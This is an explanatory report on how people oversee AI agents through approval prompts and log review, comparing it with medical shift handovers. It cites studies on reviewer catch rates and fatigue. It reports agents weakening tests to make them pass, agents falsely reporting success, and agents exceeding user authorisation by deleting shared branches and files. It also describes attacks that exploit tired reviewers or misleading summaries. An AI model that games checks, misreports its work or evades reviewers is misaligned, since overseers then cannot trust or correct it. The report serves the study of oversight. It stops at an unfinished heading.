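# Human review of fast AI agents: what brief looks, high volume and changes of reviewer do to oversight, and what medical handovers can teach

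## How people review AI agents, and why medicine is a useful comparison

Human review of AI agents means having a person approve, watch or check what the agents do. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Lawmakers rely heavily on this kind of review. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to step in and override them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

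But agents work faster than people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in two thousand.

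Hospitals face a similar problem. Patients come and go within days, the staff looking after them change with every shift, and a night doctor may have a few minutes to understand a case that a colleague has followed all week. Hospitals have tried to manage this by adjusting staffing levels, keeping the same clinician with the same patient, and setting rules for handing over cases. Whether these measures help with reviewing agents depends on how similar the two situations are.

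### One task, from instruction to result

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "fix the failing tests", where tests are small programs that check whether other code does what it should. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, breaks this job into six actions. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The result of each action shapes the next one, and this loop separates an agent from a fixed script. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat.

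A run is everything the agent does on the task, from the typed instruction to the final result. This one has six actions, but others have dozens. The trace is the log of those steps, together with any summaries the reviewer sees. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, but people often look at much less than that. For instance, when the agent passes part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's actions stay out of the main conversation, which receives only a summary.

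Even in this small job, the agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of repairing the fault in the code. The last line of the trace is the same in both cases, so the reviewer (the person who approves, watches or checks the agent's actions) has to look elsewhere to tell which one happened.

### Four points at which a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight, drawn from interviews with 17 developers and ordered by when they occur in an agent's run.

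They call the earliest one a priori control, which means setting limits before the run starts. The programmer could forbid the agent to edit the test files, which would prevent the bad repair even if nobody checked the work carefully later. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, such a rule blocks the action in every Claude Code mode. But it only works if somebody thinks of the failure in advance.

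Next comes co-planning, in which the person and the agent settle the approach before the agent changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it normally can't make edits until the person approves it. A programmer who reads "update the expected value in the test" can reject that change before the agent makes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a plan as one decision that replaces a series of step-by-step prompts. This takes much less of the person's attention, provided the agent keeps to the plan.

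During the run, a person can watch the steps and interrupt, or can answer approval prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse one action before it happens. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most file edits and commands, so the example run would produce about three prompts, one for each of the two test runs and one for the edit, if it touches a single file. If the programmer had approved the test command in advance, only the edit would need approval. Some systems also let the person do more than allow or refuse an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can return control to a person who then changes the details of an action or adds missing context.

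Post hoc review happens after the agent has finished. The programmer compares the old and new versions of the files, reads the trace, or tries out the result. This works well when mistakes can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so if the agent has weakened a test, the programmer can restore the original in a few minutes. It cannot do the same for a remote database or a live service, so if a run deletes customer records, they may be unrecoverable by the time anyone reviews it.

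Software has taken over much of the checking during a run. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal, has a second model review most actions and block the risky ones. Other designs escalate risky actions, meaning they send them to a person to decide. In both cases, a filter selects what the human reviewer sees.

### Three hazards that people tend to run together

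Complaints about agent review usually mix three problems: too little time for each item, too many items, and too many changes of reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, describes people who click through familiar prompts, grow less careful over time, and sometimes skip review when they are in a hurry. It presents habit, tiredness and deadlines as one experience. Reid and colleagues call much the same mixture "oversight saturation".

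Brief looks and high volume can each occur without the other, and they need different fixes. They are easy to confuse because a reviewer with more actions to check has less time for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with an example of two guards, which are filters that pick out an agent's risky actions and send them to a person. One guard sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. Over an eight-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer has 96 minutes for each action from the first guard and just under a minute for each from the second.

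Shortage of time limits how much a reviewer can take in. Even a reviewer who gets five prompts a day may spend only three seconds on each, because the agent is idle until they answer and they have other work to do. More time would help, as would a display that shows the consequential part of the action first.

A high volume of approval prompts weakens oversight through repetition. Someone who has allowed four hundred harmless commands will probably expect the next one to be harmless too, even with a full minute to study it. This decline in attention as prompts repeat is called approval fatigue. Showing reviewers fewer prompts might reduce it, while giving them more time for each prompt may not help.

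A change of reviewer causes a different problem. Even with only one run to review and an hour to do it, a new reviewer may not know that the previous one told the agent to leave the tests alone. This rarely affects programmers who check their own agent's work, but it starts to matter once a run outlasts a working day or an organisation gives review to a team. Efforts to reduce fatigue can also cause it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents to protect their attention, but every rotation in the middle of a run brings in someone who did not see the beginning. A process that reduces one hazard may therefore increase another, which is the practical reason for measuring them separately.

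### The comparison, term by term

| Agent review | Hospital | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Patient's stay | A case with a history that bears on the next step |
| Trace | Medical record | A written account that remains when people leave |
| Reviewer | Clinician | The person who answers for the case at a given moment |
| Change of reviewer | Shift handover | Responsibility moves, and knowledge may or may not move with it |
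| Volume of runs | Patient turnover | Each new case needs somebody to get to know it |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Turnover is when a clinician moves on to a new patient, while a handover is when another clinician takes over the care of an existing patient.

Turnover also differs from the number of patients on a ward. *Longitudinal Study of the Variation in Patient Turnover and Patient-to-Nurse Ratio* (Musy, Endrich and colleagues, 2020) tracked a Swiss university hospital in half-hour steps over three years. It defines turnover as admissions, discharges and transfers, and counts patients per nurse separately. New arrivals need a baseline assessment, so they tend to take more of a nurse's time. New runs should likewise take more of a reviewer's time. A reviewer who has the same ten runs on the screen all day has ten to understand. If each run lasts twenty minutes and another then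 replaces it, the reviewer still sees ten at a time but has 240 to understand over eight hours.

A handover is the transfer of information and responsibility from one person to the next. American writers say "handoff", but Pistillo and colleagues use that word for the growing delegation of AI research to agents. AHRQ's *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives responsibility as much weight as information. Under this guidance, the person leaving stays accountable until the person arriving has acknowledged taking over. In the agency's example, a junior doctor tells the night team that a patient is unstable and needs breathing treatment every two hours, with a blood test after each one. The junior doctor and the night doctor then discuss what to do depending on the results, and the night doctor has a chance to repeat the plan back. A reviewer handing over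 an agent that is halfway through moving a database could likewise tell the next reviewer what the agent has finished, which step is irreversible, and when to stop it. A structured handover follows a fixed list of contents, such as the hospital schemes I-PASS and SBAR.

The remaining term, continuity, can simply mean how far the same person stays responsible for the same run when reviewing agents. Medical researchers have argued over their own definition for about forty years. *Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care* sets out a common version with three parts. Relational continuity is a lasting relationship between a patient and one or more clinicians. Informational continuity means people can get the facts they need. Management continuity means the approach to treatment stays coherent when several providers share it. A trace may provide a good deal of informational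 continuity without any relational continuity.

Researchers have compared handovers across fields before. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, studied shift changes in space shuttle mission control, nuclear power plants, and railway and ambulance dispatch centres, and offered their observations as lessons for hospitals. Mission controllers and plant operators spend much of a shift watching a system that mostly works normally, so in that respect their jobs look closer to agent review than bedside nursing does. The researchers also point out that a handover can help as well as harm, since somebody with a fresh view may spot an error that the last person had stopped noticing.

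### Where the comparison may fail

A clinician who goes off shift takes away knowledge built up over hours with the patient. Many reviewers of agents never had such knowledge. They did not write the code, may have skipped most of the trace, and first see the run when a prompt appears. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had a "very surface level" understanding of code an agent had written. Perhaps changing the reviewer does little harm, because the departing reviewer knows little that a new one would lack. Or perhaps such a reviewer is always like a doctor in the first minute of a night shift, and the useful lesson from medicine is how to brief a newcomer, whether or not anybody is leaving.

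An agent also leaves a far more complete log than a patient does, and a person can stop it. Pressing one key halts Claude Code and cancels the action in progress, whereas a patient's illness continues while the next doctor reads the notes. Both advantages have limits. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs are precise about what they capture but don't contain people's intentions and background knowledge. A log can show that the last reviewer allowed an odd command without showing why. Asking the agent may not settle the question, since agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Pausing also slows the work. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite as a reason companies want to remove people from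 the process.

The work also differs. Nurses care for patients continuously, and washing, medicating and examining a patient keeps renewing what they know about that person. Approving an agent's actions is mostly a search for rare events. If one action in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time but would catch none of the harmful actions. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops or reports, weighed against false alarms, the harmless actions that the reviewer stops or flags. Because real failures are rare, measuring a catch rate may take a seeded test, in which someone places known bad items among the real ones. Hospitals have mostly judged handover schemes by the rate of medical errors afterwards, so their results do not directly predict catch rates.

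Finally, someone attacking an agent might deliberately exploit a tired reviewer, which a disease can't do to a tired doctor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. Medical evidence on overload rests on the reasonable assumption that nobody is causing it on purpose.

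None of this rules out the comparison, but each medical finding needs its own check. Someone setting up a review process has to decide what a reviewer should see, how many items to give one person and for how long, what to pass to the next person, and how to find out whether any of it works. For each decision, they need to know whether agent review fails in the same way as care does when patients turn over quickly and pass between many clinicians, and whether what helps on a ward would also help people reviewing agents.

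## Approving single actions in a few seconds

An approval prompt usually shows an agent's next command, with options to allow it once, always allow it, or refuse it. The reviewer has to decide whether the command would do harm, which is often hard to tell from its text.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a chain of shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, to check that the file existed, swap the word and search for the result. Only one word changed, but the reviewer had to decode a dense line of code to find that out. The prompt also offered an option to approve and never be asked again about `sed -i`, the command that edits files in place. Reviewers who chose it to save time would no longer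 be shown later edits of that kind.

A short command can reveal less about what it will do than a long one. `cargo build` is the usual command for compiling a program written in the Rust language, but if the project includes a malicious library, it can also copy the user's login key and change the computer's settings. The approval prompt will look the same either way. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in `setup.py`, so a reviewer who hasn't opened that file is approving unknown code. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe letting the software that checks commands in the coding tool Cursor open project files, because it could not assess some commands from their text. A person who sees only the command therefore has less information than the software.

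A command can be easy to read and still be wrong for reasons it doesn't show. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. To refuse these commands, a reviewer needs to know what the user meant and who owns the branches or job.

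The reviewer may also need to know what the agent did earlier. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a 2026 experiment on prompt design, treats four things as missing from a conventional prompt: the action's details, the policy that applies to it, the history behind it, and the combined consequence of all the steps. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver has to keep the agent's plan and current state in mind, and that current interfaces do little to help.

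Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could let this happen. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved a user who had set the agent to run without asking, and 31 involved a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fall under both). The researchers conclude that frequent and uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything.

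The reports come mostly from complaints on software sites and social media. They are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails, because someone who spots the danger in a prompt and refuses the action has no reason to complain.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how often people catch a planted dangerous command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for the test. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured.

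Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated check.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these figures:

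| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check wrongly allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a handful of prompts might do better, but these figures are little reason to expect it.

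Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a relative drop of more than two-thirds. The check's catch rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue.

But the early figure is more troubling, because reviewers who had barely started already missed about five dangerous commands in six. Something other than fatigue makes the catch rate low to begin with, and fatigue then lowers it further. On these numbers, a company that could keep all its reviewers as fresh as they were in the first few minutes would stop 17 dangerous commands in 100 instead of 5.

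### Why fresh reviewers miss so much

One likely reason is that people expect prompts to be harmless and so hardly read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners, and 47.7% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some look only at the file name or the command's title. Nearly two thirds said they check unexpected requests more carefully, but they can't notice that a request is unexpected without reading it.

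People may also defer to an agent without being worn down by a long run of prompts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with the help of a coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists went along with it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This shows experts letting an agent settle questions they were qualified to settle themselves, but it doesn't measure missed dangers, because neither option was wrong.

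Unclear text is another possible explanation. Anthropic calls its planted commands clearly dangerous, which counts against this, but it gives no example. A command that alarms a security researcher may look like any other line of code to someone else. Another experiment suggests that people can do much better when they understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions. The prompts described every action in plain language and included the recipient, the data or the amount of money.

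Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds per action. People can apparently make a fair number of good decisions in a few seconds each.

But the comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose. More than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, so participants had little chance to grow used to harmless ones. Some of the out-of-bounds actions were also much easier to judge than others. Only 21% of participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would probably welcome even unasked. A researcher would have to vary either the clarity of the wording or the frequency of bad actions, and hold the other constant, to separate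 their effects.

Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to lose, and 30.8% of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they take more care at work than on personal projects. So the testers may have been more careless than a developer would be with real code.

Yet neither higher stakes nor knowing about the risks seems to make people read prompts closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65 worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained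 after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more freely.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain these quick approvals. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers seem to treat the code as the thing to check and the approval prompt as an obstacle. The one exception was that developers who compared the old and new versions of files were less likely to approve four kinds of action without a close look, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to look at before they approve. These findings are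 self-reported, and people probably understate how often they click through.

Divided attention would produce the same neglect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person approving an agent's actions is normally also the person trying to get the work done. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Running several agents makes this worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

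None of these studies isolates a single cause. Together, they suggest that reducing the number of prompts will not help much by itself if the remaining ones still show a bare command to someone who is busy with something else and expects the command to be safe. Rewriting the prompt to state what will change, where, and whether it can be undone seems more promising, though Yan's result supports this only indirectly.

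### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic ran the study, sells the product that contains the automated check, and published the results in the announcement that made the check the default, which is a reason to examine the study's design closely.

The most obvious difference from normal use is that the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. Their unfamiliarity with it might have lowered their catch rate. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

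Each tester saw only one planted command, which kept them from becoming suspicious. But this means the 17% and the 5% come from different people, so the experiment never followed any one person's decline. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers chose the position of the planted command at random. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who studies each one. If the late group contained more of these fast clickers, its catch rate would be lower even if nobody had become tired. Choosing the position at random before each session, and counting the people who dropped out before reaching it, would remove most of this doubt.

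The post also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment. A reviewer who refused every prompt would have a catch rate of 100% but would be useless. Anthropic's earlier tests do give a figure for the check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff.

Those earlier tests also suggest that the automated check handles clearly dangerous commands better than the ones that actually cause trouble. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, one user had asked for a code change to be cleaned up, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. The person who typed the request would know whether they meant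 that, but Anthropic's testers could not draw on such knowledge because the planted command had nothing to do with anything they wanted. The experiment therefore leaves out the cases where a human reviewer can contribute most.

Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of task.

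The gap between 800 commands and 6 is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the ranking for obviously dangerous commands. The exact catch rate and the steepness of the decline are much less certain. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the experiment if careful reviewers do far better than average ones, but the experiment does not show how much better they do.

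### What a 97% approval rate can and cannot show

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is not evidence of it.

Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. Then:

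approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, *p* is 0.001. Going from a reviewer who catches nothing to one who catches everything then changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost all the variation comes from *f*, the refusals of harmless actions. Here are four imaginary reviewers, each of whom sees 10,000 prompts of which 10 are dangerous:

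| Reviewer | Prompts refused | Dangerous ones caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 300 at random | 300 | 0.3 on average | 97% |
| Refuses all 10 dangerous ones and 290 harmless ones | 300 | 10 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches everything and the other almost nothing. The perfect reviewer approves more prompts than either. So a rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that people have become less attentive, or that agents now propose fewer objectionable actions.

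Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to refuse some things. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

### People who turn the prompts off

A catch rate describes only the prompts that people see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run nearly anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned on the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

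People who let an agent act without approving each step have not necessarily given up on oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data published in February, found that as people gained experience, they used full automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

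The company thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study compares users at different levels of experience and cannot show why they differ. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of the user's experience.

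Most interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

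For most actions, watching and interrupting may be a reasonable substitute for approval, since a user can restore a badly edited file. But if an action is irreversible, interrupting even a second later is too late. In a sample of nearly a million actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Among the file accidents that Zhong and colleagues studied where the outcome was known, 40% led to losses that nobody could fully recover.

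## Checking an agent's log or finished work

A reviewer who checks a finished run must work out what the agent did and then judge the whole result. They can spend minutes on this, whereas people often answer an approval prompt in seconds. But they have much more to read, and the effects of a mistake may appear far from the mistake itself.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of those 68 runs. A human reviewer who found the right lines could often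 have spotted the problem. These figures are approximate, because a language model labelled the runs and nobody has yet checked a sample of the labels by hand.

Finding the right lines in a log is hard because most of them are irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed for verification. The rest were page loads, scrolling, dead ends and repeated attempts.

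Corrections give reviewers more to read. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they ask an agent to fix one fault, they have to review all the code again because the agent may have changed other parts.

### When the agent's own report is wrong

Reading the agent's closing report is much quicker than reading the log, but the report may be false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but it had only listed them.

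Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, because researchers count different things. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) covers 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. It reports a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them. But the scoring formula used in the study missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. The formula also can't detect a false claim that tests passed, because it uses only which code changed.

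In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention what it had left unread. The researchers designed the tasks to look for this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work may well be lower.

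*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In about 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. This count leaves out every false report that the developer believed, which are the ones that matter most for review.

When an agent's final report is false, it seems usually to claim success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers can usually believe an agent that admits a problem and should concentrate on checking claims of success.

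### An experiment with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people check finished code when nothing warns them of a fault. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible failure in two others, where it failed the supplied checks. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed them.

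The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent before handing the work over. They fixed the silent defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 cases with a usable result.

One task was to calculate a gym member's total charges minus refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

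The researchers traced how far each participant's checking went:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant.

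The catch rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The rate also rose with the reviewer's skill in Python. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

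Anthropic's 1,053 testers did much worse with approval prompts, but they were making quick decisions about single commands. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also found faults in two tasks out of three, far more often than most reviewers would, and this probably kept them more suspicious.

### Why confidence and time are poor guides

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually sure that their code was right, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%). If a manager had ordered a second review whenever confidence was 3 or lower, those reviews would have covered only nine of the missed defects.

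After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but their average confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may be particular to the experiment. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions, so they checked more thoroughly.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output meets some condition. Participants judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Written explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation.

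Spending longer on a task doesn't necessarily mean reviewing it better. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time is partly a result of finding the defect, because participants then had to correct it and run the checks again. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task than on the refund task (8.7 minutes against 6.1), yet caught far fewer defects in it. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each item might only lead them to do ten minutes of generic checking.

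Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness have the same weakness. They rated themselves higher on tasks where they caught the defect, but they did so afterwards, when they already knew they had found something. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who was reviewing well.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people.

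Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%, so some of the drop is probably due to chance.

### Three attempts to make logs easier to check

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that tried this with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

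The first study used the existing display, which showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure.

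Many participants found the log long and repetitive, and some looked mainly at the final answer. Reading the log did not always help. One person read there that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary that the researchers made by hand. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account linked to screenshots, and a "specification", which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it accurately 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification.

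Each summary came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of this difference. Participants also took longer with the specification, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Their explanations may be more useful than their scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but it can leave out the detail that would show where a sensible step went wrong.

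In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full log. Each requirement in it had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half the answers were wrong.

People who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

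People who missed an error became more confident that the answer was right. Their average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, though with so few people the size of this effect is very uncertain. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled them in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick beside that requirement.

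Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work. A display might make more difference to someone who would not redo the task, but it could also mislead them more.

### The shortcuts reviewers take

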